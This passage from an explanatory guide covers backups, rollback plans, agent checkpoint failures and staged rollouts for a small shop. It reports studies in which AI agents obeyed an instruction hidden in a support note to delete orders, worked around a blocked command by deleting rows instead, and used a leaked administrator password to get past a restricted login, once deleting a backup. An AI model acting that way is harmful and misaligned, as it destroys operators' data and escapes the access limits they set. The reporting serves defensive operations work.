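Suppose instead that one login can delete all three, and that in 2% of the cases where the operator needs a backup, the mistake that destroyed the original has deleted the copies too. The chance of losing everything is then:

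0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

That is 21 times the first estimate. A fourth copy under the same login would barely help, because it would leave the 2% untouched. Moving one of the three existing copies out of the login's reach would help far more:

0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.003

These figures are invented, but PocketOS had the problem they illustrate. Its live data and volume backups depended on the same volume and the same token, so counting them as two safeguards would have been a mistake.

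The failures at GitLab were linked in less obvious ways. The engineer was emptying folders only because the replica had already failed, so losing one copy made losing the other more likely. Staff had left the disk snapshots off because they trusted the daily dumps, which weren't working. Nobody tested any of the methods, so faults in several could build up unnoticed.

### Experiments with mistakes in databases

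Kaya and colleagues measured how much difference backups and restricted logins make when an agent works directly in a database. They first tested without an agent, running 22 scripted mistakes, such as dropping a table or updating every row at once, on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. They marked every fiftieth record as protected. After each mistake, they tried to recover the data with the database's own tools and counted a permanent loss if any protected record was still missing or altered.

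With no preparation, 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of mistake and database ended in permanent loss, but none did with the minimum backup that each vendor's documentation describes. This backup included a change log on every database except SQLite, where the researchers copied the file.

The test was easy because nobody used the database between the backup and the mistake. It confirms that the vendors' instructions work but doesn't measure how many new orders a busy shop would lose. On SQLite, the shop would lose every order placed since the backup.

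The researchers then gave similar databases to agents built on four open models small enough to run on a laptop. They used nine database systems and 12 tasks, most of which contained a hazard. One task asked the agent to free space on a nearly full disk. Another asked it to summarise support notes, one of which contained a hidden instruction to delete all cancelled orders. The researchers ran 432 trials on each system with the login from its quick-start guide, often an administrator's. They ran another 432 on each system except SQLite, which has no user accounts, with a login limited to the rights needed for ordinary work.

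These trials had no prepared backups, so only the scripted tests show what a full backup achieves. The number of trials with permanent loss was as follows:

| Database system | Any protected records lost, default login | Any protected records lost, restricted login | Original records lost, default login | Original records lost, restricted login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
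| ClickHouse | 17 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Kafka | 49 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| MySQL | 66 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| SQLite | 67 | not tested | 27 | not tested |
| Valkey | 57 | 1 | 48 | 0 |

The columns for original records leave out trials that destroyed only a backup. The researchers had put a copy of the orders table next to the original, under the same login. Of the 392 trials with a loss under the default login, 215 destroyed only this copy. In 154 of these, the agent was told to remove every table not on a list, and the list omitted the backup. In the other 61, the agent deleted the backup to free disk space. The shop would have kept its orders in these trials but lost its protection against a later mistake.

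Cassandra did best because it automatically takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table. Agents destroyed protected records in 62 trials with the default login, and the snapshots restored them every time. Changes to individual rows don't trigger a snapshot, which explains the one loss under the restricted login. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default. The researchers ran their recovery within seconds of the mistake, so an operator who took ten minutes to notice would have lost more than the results table shows.

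The restricted login mainly blocked commands that empty or delete a whole collection of data. On Valkey this removed nearly all the losses, because most came from a command that empties a whole database. The test made that error unusually likely because every session started in the live data. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the restricted login protected the backup copy but hardly changed the loss of original records, because it still allowed changing and deleting rows, which an application normally needs to do. Under the default login, about half of PostgreSQL's losses of original records came from agents that obeyed the instruction hidden in the support note, and the restricted login also allowed that deletion.

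Blocking one command didn't always stop agents from deleting data. In the disk-space task, agents that couldn't drop or empty a table deleted rows from it instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

The researchers had also left an administrator's password in one of the tables. It appeared in the output of 106 trials with the restricted login, and agents used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a requested change that their own login didn't allow. In one trial the agent used it to delete the backup of the orders table. As at PocketOS, the separate login failed to protect the backup because the agent could find the password.

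After a mistake, the operator also needs to know what to restore. In at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent left no usable report, usually because it ran out of turns before writing one. Kaya and colleagues therefore advise comparing the database's state before and after, instead of relying on the agent's report.

The 432 trials per row make the differences between systems look more certain than they are, because the researchers repeated the same 12 tasks with different wordings and models, and repetitions usually ended the same way. They also decided to count original records separately only after seeing the first results. They tested no leading commercial models, which may make fewer mistakes, though the largest model they tried lost data about as often as the small ones.

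### Accidents with files

Coding agents work on files more often than in databases, and many users rely on Git, which records versions of a project's files, to undo mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub's bug-report pages, and the rest from forums, social media, blogs and a database of security flaws. The researchers analysed the harm in 207 of them, of which 158 described confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated a possible attack.

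Among the reports that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% described a loss that couldn't be fully undone (23% total, 17% partial). Another 29% described losses that took substantial effort to recover, for example from a backup, and 31% described losses that were easy to reverse with a tool such as Git.

Git has limits similar to those of a snapshot on the same disk. It doesn't protect work the user hasn't committed or files outside the project, where the harm occurred in 42% of the reports. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete along with everything else. A backup made before an agent starts work should therefore include every file the agent can write to and be stored where the agent has no write access.

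The 40% figure probably overstates how often agents' accidents are permanent, because people are probably more likely to report losing years of photographs than a deletion they undid with one command. People can't report losses they never notice, which biases the figure somewhat in the other direction. The sample excludes sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show how often accidents happen.

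Backups wouldn't have prevented all of this permanent harm either. Leaks of passwords and other secrets made up 17% of the operations in the reports. Restoring a file doesn't make a leaked password secret again, so the operator has to replace it.

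## What makes a rollback plan work?

A rollback plan works only if it covers everything the change affected, including data and anything outside the system. Operators use "rollback" for three different operations, and none undoes every effect of a change.

### Code, data and outside effects

Reinstalling the previous version of a program is usually quick and stops the faulty version from doing more harm, but it leaves the data that version has already written unchanged. Some operators keep the old environment running beside the new one so they can send users back almost instantly. AWS's migration guidance lists "zero data loss" as an advantage of this method only for stateless services, which keep no data between requests, so the advantage does not extend to a shop with a database of orders.

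Restoring old data brings back what a wrong command destroyed, but discards every good record written since the recovery point. It can also break the program, for example if the new version expects a column that the restored data lacks.

Neither operation can recall an email or a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, notes that such effects often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback mechanism. The operator can then only take a compensating action, such as a refund, which may repair only part of the harm. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by agents, counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged.

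One faulty release may need all three kinds of repair. Suppose a shop installs a version that overcharges for shipping, and 200 customers order before the operator notices. Reinstalling the old code stops further overcharges. Restoring the database would delete the 200 orders along with their wrong totals, so the operator should correct the totals in place. The operator then refunds the difference and sends a corrected receipt, because the first one can't be recalled.

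It helps to sort actions before starting by how fully their effects can be undone or offset. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classifies each action in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorization for non-compensable actions. If an agent runs unattended, its owner has to give that authorization beforehand.

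### What to write down before the change

A usable plan has five parts, which the operator should write before making the change.

- **The trigger** is a measurement and a limit, such as more than 1% of checkouts failing over five minutes. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* recommends starting a rollback automatically on conditions defined in advance.
- **The exact steps** are commands in order, with specific versions. "Reinstall build 812" is better than "reinstall the previous version", because after a failed attempt at a fix the previous version may be the faulty one. AWS calls a predefined procedure of this kind a runbook.
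- **The time needed** sets a deadline for the decision. If the shop opens at 8:00, the rollback takes 70 minutes and checking takes another 20, the operator has to decide by 6:30.
- **The point of no return** is the step after which the written procedure no longer works, such as deleting an old column or sending the first email to customers.
- **The result of a trial** includes its date, how long it took and what went wrong.

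A fixed trigger, such as a script that compares a failure rate with a limit, doesn't depend on an agent noticing a problem. This makes it especially useful for agents, which often fail to act on signs of trouble. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the labelling.

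### How a renamed column blocks the way back

Suppose the operator renames the `status` column in the shop's orders table to `order_state` and installs version 2 of the program, which uses the new name. Half an hour later, the operator discovers that version 2 calculates tax wrongly and reinstalls version 1. Version 1 still queries `status`, which no longer exists, so the rollback makes every order page fail.

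The rename causes trouble even if version 2 is sound, because until the installation finishes, part of the shop is running a version that uses the wrong name. GitLab warns in its developer documentation that a standard rename requires downtime for this reason.

A safer method, known as expand and contract, keeps both columns for a while. Hodgson (2023) describes it for a blog whose `is_published` field gives way to one called `pub_state`. In the shop, it would take six stages:

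| Stage | Program reads | Program writes | How to undo the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty `order_state` column | `status` | `status` | Delete the empty column |
| 2. Install a version that writes to both | `status` | Both | Reinstall version 1 |
| 3. Copy the old values into the new column | `status` | Both | Nothing to undo |
| 4. Install a version that reads the new column | `order_state` | Both | Reinstall the stage 2 version |
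| 5. Install a version that ignores the old column | `order_state` | `order_state` | Reinstall the stage 4 version |
| 6. Delete `status` | `order_state` | `order_state` | Recreate the column and refill it |

The new column has to accept empty values at first. Existing rows have no value for it yet, so requiring one would turn a harmless addition into a migration problem (Microsoft, 2026). For the same reason, before stage 5 the operator has to remove any rule that requires a value in `status`.

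Hodgson points out that each stage is compatible with the one before it, but that doesn't make it safe to go back two stages at once. After stage 5, new orders have no `status`, so the version from stage 2 would show their status as blank. The operator would have to fill in `status` from `order_state` before rolling back. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* likewise has developers ignore a column in the code in one release and delete it in a later one.

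Going back to version 1 after stage 3 can leave `order_state` out of date, because version 1 updates only `status`. Suppose order 1041 is "paid" in both columns after the copy, and version 1 then marks it "shipped". If the operator later moves the readers to `order_state`, the order appears as "paid" again and someone may ship it twice. *Zero downtime PostgreSQL migration* warns against letting old writers run after the copy is complete, unless the database keeps the columns consistent. An operator who goes back to version 1 should repeat stage 3 before moving the readers.

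Changing the format of stored files or of messages between programs raises the same difficulty. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* says such changes are the most common reason Amazon's engineers can't roll back. Its main example is a service that switches its file format from XML to JSON. The engineers first install a version that can read both formats but still writes XML, and check that every server has it. They usually wait a few days before installing a version that writes JSON. They can reverse either step by itself, but the original version can't read JSON files. The wait gives them time to find out whether they need to return to the original version before the service starts writing JSON.

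Even changing a single number can block a rollback. The same AWS article describes two servers that send each other a signal every five seconds and close the connection if none arrives in time. If an engineer changes the interval to ten seconds on one server, the other will keep closing the connection.

### Testing the way back

An operator who installs the new version on a test copy and immediately reinstalls the old one learns very little. In Amazon's example, that test would pass even if the new version wrote JSON from the start, because nothing would have written a file in between. A useful trial includes new data:

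1. Restore a recent backup to a separate copy of the system, with real emails and payments switched off.
2. Install the new version there.
3. Create, edit and cancel some orders, and let each scheduled job run at least once.
4. Reinstall the old version, following the written steps exactly and timing them.
5. Open and edit the orders from step 3, and compare the number of orders with what it should be.

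Testing the old version on data written by the new one can reveal faults that neither version shows alone. For example, the new version might let staff mark an order "part-shipped", and the old version might crash on any order with that label. The operator can then make the old version accept the label before releasing the new one.

Amazon's engineers test rollbacks by installing a change on about half the servers, then on the rest, and then rolling it back, while test traffic constantly reads and writes records. AWS describes two changes that passed testing but failed in live use. One test system had only one server for each service, and the other updated all its servers at once, so old and new versions never ran together in either. A solo operator with one server may still have two versions running together if a scheduled job on another machine uses the same database.

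The trial can't show whether a refund works, because payments are switched off. The operator has to test refunds separately, in the payment provider's test mode if there is one.

### Compensating actions and repeated requests

Compensation works best when the operator pairs each step with its reversal in advance. Database researchers call this a saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes as a long transaction split into smaller ones, each with a single operation that can undo its effects. For example, a shop might reserve stock, charge a card and book a courier. If the booking fails, it refunds the card and then releases the stock. Some agent systems instead ask the model to find the right reversal and its inputs after a failure. *RAC* criticises this approach because the model may invent the reversal or its inputs.

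Before compensating for an action, an operator has to know whether it took place. Suppose an agent requests a refund and the connection drops. The customer may get the money twice if the agent assumes the refund failed and sends it again, or get nothing if the agent assumes it succeeded. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, never treats a timeout, a missing response or a crash as evidence that an action didn't happen.

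Many services solve half of this problem with an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without acting again. If a service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check for the refund and send it only if it doesn't exist. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* notes that this is safe only if any earlier refund is already visible when the agent checks.

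Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured how much each part of a recovery method contributes by interrupting a program as it carried out agents' requests on a simulated ticket system. The full version recorded each action before starting it, attached a fixed key to it and checked the ticket system after a crash. It repeated none of 200 interrupted or resent actions, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117. When Xu removed only the check after a crash, the program still made no duplicates, but it couldn't determine whether the action had happened in all 100 cases where it had crashed after acting.

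The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, which would matter little for an agent that takes several seconds between actions. The ticket system honoured every key, but real services may not.

### Planarian's recorded reversals

*Planarian* automates compensation for databases. A program between the agent and the database intercepts each statement. In a single transaction, it saves the rows that the statement will affect, runs the statement and records which rows it touched. To roll back, Planarian undoes the statements in reverse order and restores the agent's files and running programs from a snapshot. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, so it may avoid repeating it.

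On 50 tasks with a PostgreSQL database, Planarian added 3% to the total time. Each database request took 1.3 times as long, but most of the total time was spent waiting for the model. The largest reported benefit was in the game Mario, where the agent scored 15 times as high when it could return to an earlier point after losing. Scores in two other games were 1.4 times as high. In a control test, taking snapshots without being able to return to them also raised the score somewhat, possibly because it changed the game's timing. The experiments show that going back helps an agent explore, but they don't measure how much damage the database reversals prevent.

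Planarian works only if a reversal exists and succeeds. The prototype handles only database statements and rejects any that it can't reverse, so it couldn't send a payment. It also assumes that nobody else changes the data, which is rarely true of a live shop. Suppose an agent wrongly cuts the stock of a product from 10 to 8, and a customer then buys one, leaving 7. Restoring the saved row sets the stock to 10, although only 9 remain. A reversal that adds 2 to the current stock would correctly give 9.

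### What a restored agent forgets

Many harnesses can save a checkpoint of an agent's progress and return to it after an error. This restores the agent's records of its own work but doesn't undo changes it made in outside services. If an agent pays a bill and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, it has no record of paying and may pay again.

An idempotency key should prevent this, but it fails if the agent generates a new key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using Claude Code with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that recognised duplicates by their reference number. The agent crashed after making a transfer, and the harness restored it to a checkpoint from just before the transfer. In all 10 trials, the agent sent the money again under a new reference number and the bank accepted the second transfer. In 10 trials without a restore,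 the agent never paid twice.

Ten trials with one model can't show how often this happens elsewhere, but the cause is clear. The agent chose the reference number after the checkpoint, so restoring the checkpoint erased it. An ordinary program that did the same would fail too. With an agent, the model may also reword the rest of the request, so a service can't reliably catch the duplicate by comparing texts.

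Restoring an agent can bring back used approvals in the same way. In two trials, the restored agent again held a single-use approval it had already used. A service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it both times, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

Zheng and colleagues propose logging each irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare any new request with the log. If the request had the same purpose as a logged action, the agent would receive the old response and the action would not run again. If the request differed, for example in its recipient, the system would block it until the agent explicitly started a new branch of work. The researchers haven't built this, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request. A lone operator can take a simpler measure and have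 the harness create the key and save it outside the checkpoint before sending the request.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, tested restores in five widely different systems: LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B. They ran 347 tasks on each, 1,735 runs in all, returned to one randomly chosen checkpoint per run and looked for five kinds of failure:

| What went wrong after the restore | Share of runs |
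|---|---|
| A repeated step gave a different result | 67.7% |
| The checkpoint had left out something the agent needed | 67.2% |
| Restored parts came from different moments | 28.2% |
| Something outside had changed since the checkpoint | 11.4% |
| The agent lost its record of an outside effect | 2.3% |

The researchers counted any difference that could alter the task's outcome as a failure, so most of these failures may have done no harm. The last figure is low because few tasks involved outside services, and it would probably be higher for agents that send messages or payments.

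When a restore combines saved state from different moments, an agent can rely on a check that no longer applies. For instance, it might fix a file, test it and record that the test passed. If the restore brings back the unfixed file but keeps the record, the agent may release the faulty version. The operator or harness should therefore discard old test results after a restore and rerun the tests. E2B avoided this failure because it saves files and memory together.

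Changing whether an agent records an action before or after taking it doesn't solve the problem of forgotten effects. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows, each with an outside action such as a payment, and interrupted them between the action and the checkpoint that recorded it. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the agent acted first, typically because it repeated the action, and in 93 when it recorded first, typically because it skipped an action that had never happened. The interruption always came at the worst moment, so the rates don't measure how often recovery fails in ordinary use. But the results show that the agent needs a safeguard outside its checkpoint, such as a fixed key or a separate record of effects.

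*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent must not be able to alter the record of what it has done. In the paper's example, an agent buying one laptop for a school authorises payment to one supplier, then returns to a checkpoint to compare another. The restored files show no purchase, so only a protected record of the payment can stop the agent from buying a second laptop.

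Restoring an agent may also fail to fix the original mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, returning the agent to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

### When an agent's code fails halfway

An agent can repeat its actions even when nothing has been restored. Many agents write short programs that make several changes in a row. If the third change fails after the first two have taken effect, the agent may rewrite the whole program and run it again, repeating the first two.

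In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 13,988 recorded agent runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday services such as shopping, email and payments. They found 1,897 blocks of code that failed after at least one write. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the earlier writes again.

Repeating a write is often harmless, for example when it sets an address to the same value. To measure actual harm, the researchers replayed a sample of 200 failures and compared the databases before and after. They confirmed that earlier writes had taken effect in 145, and could judge the outcome in 143. In 30 of those, the agent went on to do something the task didn't allow, and the harm was still there when the run ended. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated the rate at 24.6%, with a plausible range of 15.6% to 34.4%.

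Twenty of the 30 cases were duplicates, which a key might have prevented. In four, the agent deleted existing data, such as the contents of a shopping cart. In the other six, it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The researchers acknowledge that some of those mistakes might have occurred without any failure.

The rate may not apply to current agents. Only 9 of the 200 sampled failures came from models released in 2026. One setup of a small open model produced more than half of the confirmed cases, and nearly all of these involved the shopping service.

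In a pilot with 17 of the failures, Trofimov and Novikov asked a model to label each operation so that the harness could block repeats. Harm didn't noticeably fall, because the model gave the same operation a new label when it rewrote the code. They then calculated that if the harness had built the labels from the content of each request, it would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. But it would also have matched writes that the task required in 30 runs, such as putting a product back in the cart after emptying it.

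The researchers suggest holding back all the writes until the whole block succeeds, though they haven't tested this. If every write goes to one database, the agent can use an ordinary transaction. If the writes go to separate services, the agent should look up which ones took effect and write new code only for the rest.

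## How does a staged rollout limit harm, and can one operator run it?

A staged rollout limits how many users a fault reaches before the operator rolls the change back. Large services stage changes with live traffic, but a small service has only enough traffic to reveal the worst faults, so a solo operator often has to stage changes another way.

### How a canary works

Google compares the canary with the rest of the service, which it calls the control. The process has five steps:

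1. Install the new version on a small part of the service and leave the rest on the old one.
2. Choose what to measure and how much worse the canary may be.
3. Send live requests to both versions for a set time.
4. Compare the two sets of measurements.
5. Roll back if the canary is clearly worse. Otherwise, give the new version a larger share and repeat.

In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of the requests it handles. If it runs as a canary on 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. An operator who watches the total error rate could easily miss that rise, so the monitoring has to count errors separately for each version.

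The old and new versions should run at the same time. If the operator replaces the whole service and compares the results with earlier figures, any difference may come from the time of day or the day of the week. After a Monday release, for example, the operator might be comparing a working day with a weekend. An operator with only one server can run both versions on it.

Even the age of a running program can distort the comparison, because a program that has just started uses memory differently. CloudKitchens, which processes food orders, therefore starts fresh copies of the old version and compares the canary with those (Dauginis and Chen, *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*).

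### Size, duration and measures

A larger canary shows sooner whether a release has problems, but it exposes more users to them. Running the canary longer gives more evidence but delays the next release, since Google advises running only one canary at a time.

The choice of measures affects how long a canary must run and how large it must be. Failed requests show up quickly, while a slowly growing queue may take longer to detect or need a larger canary. Google recommends at most a dozen measures, chosen for how well they indicate problems that users would notice, such as errors and slow responses. Processor use is a poor choice for a website because it can rise without harming anyone, and operators learn to ignore a canary that raises false alarms. The first, small stage can check only for crashes and failed requests, and later stages can add subtler measures.

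An operator with few servers may not be able to choose the canary's size. CloudKitchens at first added one canary copy and one comparison copy of each program, so if a program normally ran as two copies, the canary was one of four, or 25%. The company later made its load balancer, which distributes requests among the copies, send the canary a chosen share of traffic.

### Google's automatic verdicts

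Google runs a shared service that evaluates canaries for its other teams. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that the service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A separate rollout tool installs the canary and requests an evaluation. The service compares the canary with a control group, using at least five minutes of data, and returns PASS, FAIL or, if it can't reach a verdict, NONE. If any check fails, the result is FAIL. The rollout tool then continues, rolls back or alerts someone.

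The service also chooses default measures and learns how much each one normally varies. However, if an operator keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually treats the bad behaviour as normal. Users have also ignored correct warnings and released broken versions.

Retries weaken a canary even if the software doesn't adapt to the results. Suppose a noisy check catches a fault 80% of the time. If an agent reruns the check until it passes, the faulty version has a 49% chance of passing within three tries (1 − 0.8³). An automatic stop rule should therefore limit retries as well as errors.

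### How many requests a canary needs

If a fault makes a share *p* of requests fail, each request succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* requests that the canary handles succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Take a shop that receives 1,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them, or 50, to the canary:

| Share of requests that fail | Requests needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Time needed at 50 requests a day |
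|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | About 7 hours |
| 5% | 59 | Just over a day |
| 1% | 299 | 6 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 days |

The small canary also protects almost nobody from the rarest fault in the table. The first failure comes after 1,000 requests on average, which takes one day if every user has the new version and 20 days with the canary. Either way, about one request fails before the operator has any sign of the fault.

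The canary helps far more with severe faults. If the new version fails every request and the operator takes an hour to roll back, about 42 requests fail in a full release and about two with the canary. A shop of this size could reasonably run a canary for a day to catch severe faults, and look for rare ones by testing on a copy.

These waiting times are optimistic because they assume that the old version never fails. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of requests, and a fault in the new one raises this to 0.2%. Over 2,995 requests, the operator would expect about three failures from a sound version and six from the faulty one. If the operator rolled back at six or more failures, they would reject about 8% of sound versions and miss about 45% of faulty ones. Getting both error rates down to 5% would take about 17,000 canary requests, or 11 months.

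Better statistics help a little. CloudKitchens found that Fisher's exact test, which compares the failure counts of two groups, worked much better on small samples than its earlier method. But no test can find a fault that the canary never triggers, such as one that affects only customers in a country the canary has had no orders from.

Some faults also appear late. A program that produces invoices at the end of the month could pass a two-week canary without running once. For slow work, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one complete unit of work takes.

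### Staging by batches

A solo operator can often stage a change by object instead of by user. The objects can be records, files, servers or customer accounts. The operator changes one and checks it, changes a small batch and checks that, and then does the rest.

Suppose the shop has to recalculate the prices of 10,000 products:

1. Change one product and look at its page. This catches a fault that ruins every price.
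2. Change 20 more, chosen at random. If the fault ruins at least 14% of prices, there is a 95% chance that this batch contains one.
3. Change 300 more. The same chance now applies to faults that ruin 1%.
4. Change the rest in batches of 500, checking each batch before starting the next.

The detection formula for requests also works for objects, with *p* as the share of objects that the change ruins. But the operator doesn't have to wait for customers. A script can check 300 prices in seconds, while the shop's canary needs six days to receive 300 requests.

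The sample should be random because the first 20 products in the database are probably the oldest and may all be alike. It also makes sense to add a few unusual products, such as one with no price or one sold in another currency.

The check has to differ from the calculation, or it will repeat the same mistake. For example, it could confirm that no price has fallen below what the shop paid for the product.

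The script should stop automatically if an object fails the check, the number of changed objects differs from the batch size, or the check gives no result. The last case is easy to overlook. If the script treats a crashed check as one that found no errors, it will carry on through all 10,000 products.

Batches are less useful when the harm appears only after customers use the changed objects. In that case, the operator has to pause between batches long enough to let them do so.

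### Why the change must stay fixed

If an agent notices a small error after the third batch, corrects its script and carries on, the earlier checks no longer apply because they tested a different script.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that when an agent rewrites its own prompts, memory or tools, the new version must stay frozen while the system tests it, first offline and then as a canary. If the agent changed itself during the canary, the result would count as a new candidate and have to pass the tests again, unless a separately justified method covered learning during the trial.

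If the code changed halfway through the shop's 60-day canary, the new version would handle only 1,500 requests, and the chance of revealing the 0.1% fault would fall from 95% to 78%. If the agent changed the code every day, the chance would be only 5% for each version.

The harness can enforce this rule automatically. It computes a checksum of the script and its settings before the first batch and recomputes it before each later batch. If the checksum has changed, the rollout starts again from one object.

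Lonkar also wants the stop conditions fixed in advance, and warns against repeatedly checking an ordinary statistical test during the canary, because each extra check makes a false alarm more likely. A fixed limit, such as stopping at the third failed order, avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a statistical test.

Lonkar suggests that a shadow mode or human approval may be more appropriate than live execution for an agent that can change records or trigger outside actions. In shadow mode, the agent would propose actions without carrying them out, so a solo operator could also use it. The proposal's only experiment is a simulation of the offline statistics, so there is no evidence yet of how the canary stage would work with a real agent.

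### Changes that can't be staged

Some changes take effect everywhere at once. If every part of a service uses the same database, deleting a column affects the canary and the control together. The same applies to changing a shared password or a tax setting with only one value.

Comparing a canary with the old version can mislead an operator when the release breaks the old version. CloudKitchens had outages in which a new version changed the format of shared data and the old version couldn't read it. The canary had fewer errors than the control because only the canary could read the new format. An operator who looked only at the comparison would have extended the release and taken the old version's failures as further evidence for it. Absolute limits help, such as stopping the release if orders for the whole shop fall below a set number.

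An operator can sometimes restructure a change so that it can be rolled out in stages. Splitting a schema change into compatible steps, as in the renamed-column example, lets the programs that use the schema move over gradually. Replacing a global setting with one for each customer lets the operator change it for a few customers at a time.

If neither is possible, the operator can at least try the new setting where no customer depends on it. After two outages in October 2025, Microsoft planned a safeguard of this kind for Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to customers' applications. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes a spare process on each server that loads every new configuration first. The processes that handle traffic load it only if the spare one succeeds. A solo operator can do much the same by starting a second copy of a program with the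 new settings and sending it a few test requests.

### Two outages without staging

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on its customers' computers. The company released new versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company also frequently sent out files of detection rules, which didn't go through the same stages.

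On 19 July 2024, one of these files made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to rules written for 21 input values when the program supplied only 20. Tests and earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program had never needed to read it. The new file required a specific value there, so the program tried to read past the end of the list and crashed.

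CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). Any Windows computer with a recent version of Falcon that received the file in those 78 minutes was exposed. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

A canary release to just a handful of computers would probably have revealed this fault within minutes, because the program crashed the next time Windows sent it a notification of the relevant type. The operator would have needed to count the computers that stopped sending data, since a crashed machine may send no error report. CrowdStrike has since added staged deployment for these files, with a waiting period after each stage.

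Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar outage on 18 November 2025. One of its systems produced a new file every few minutes to help recognise automated visitors, and sent it to every machine in the network. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. This pushed the file past the traffic software's limit of 200 entries, and the software failed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was working after nearly six.

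The database was changed gradually, but this didn't protect users because the system that built the file sent each new version to the entire network at once. That system sometimes queried an updated part of the database and sometimes an old part, so every five minutes it could send either a good or a bad file. The service kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack.

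InfoQ (2026) notes that Cloudflare already released its software in stages but used to send configuration changes worldwide within seconds, because attackers change their methods quickly. Cloudflare now releases most internal configuration changes gradually, with automatic rollback, and claims that the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic today.

### Faults that pass every stage

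Google began releasing a new cloud service feature region by region on 29 May 2025, but the faulty part of the code never ran during the rollout. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that only a certain policy change could trigger it. When that change arrived on 12 June, it took effect worldwide and caused an outage. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, points to the lack of a gradual rollout for the policy. A solo operator who installs code with a feature switched off should treat switching it on as a separate change and stage that too.

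On 29 October 2025, a faulty Azure Front Door configuration passed every health check because the crash came later, during a delayed cleanup task. By then the configuration had spread worldwide and replaced the "last known good" copy kept for rollback. Microsoft has since lengthened the wait between stages, which increased the time for a full rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45. An operator should keep several earlier versions, because the latest version to pass the checks may contain the same fault.

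Before the other October outage, the staging system had blocked a faulty configuration, but engineers bypassed the system during a manual cleanup. An agent with permission to skip a stage could make the same mistake.

A health check can also pass too early. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an incident that began on 30 September 2026. A gradual update to network gateways had been on hold, and when the hold expired, many updates resumed within a short time and overloaded a shared service. Some gateways had two copies so that one could work while the other restarted, but the first copy reported that it was healthy before it had recovered its settings. The update moved on to the second copy, and customers lost their connection. A solo operator should use a real task, such as placing a test order, as the check between stages, because a program can report that it is running before it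 can do any work.

### Measured benefits

The available figures on how much canarying helps come from companies that built their own systems. Davidovič and Beyer say that Google's canarying service has "likely prevented hundreds" of serious outages, and that groups without it have noticeably more of them. Those groups may differ in other ways, though, and they acknowledge that the effect is very hard to measure. The team considered measuring it by ignoring some of the service's warnings at random, but expected the size of outages to vary too much for a clear result.

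Dauginis and Chen report that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases at CloudKitchens in the third quarter of 2025. An improved system caught 82% more bad releases than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by 28%, so it caught about 42% more per canary release. Detection may have improved, or engineers may have written more faulty code. The count of bad releases is also uncertain, because the company labels some releases by hand and uses a language model to classify the rest.

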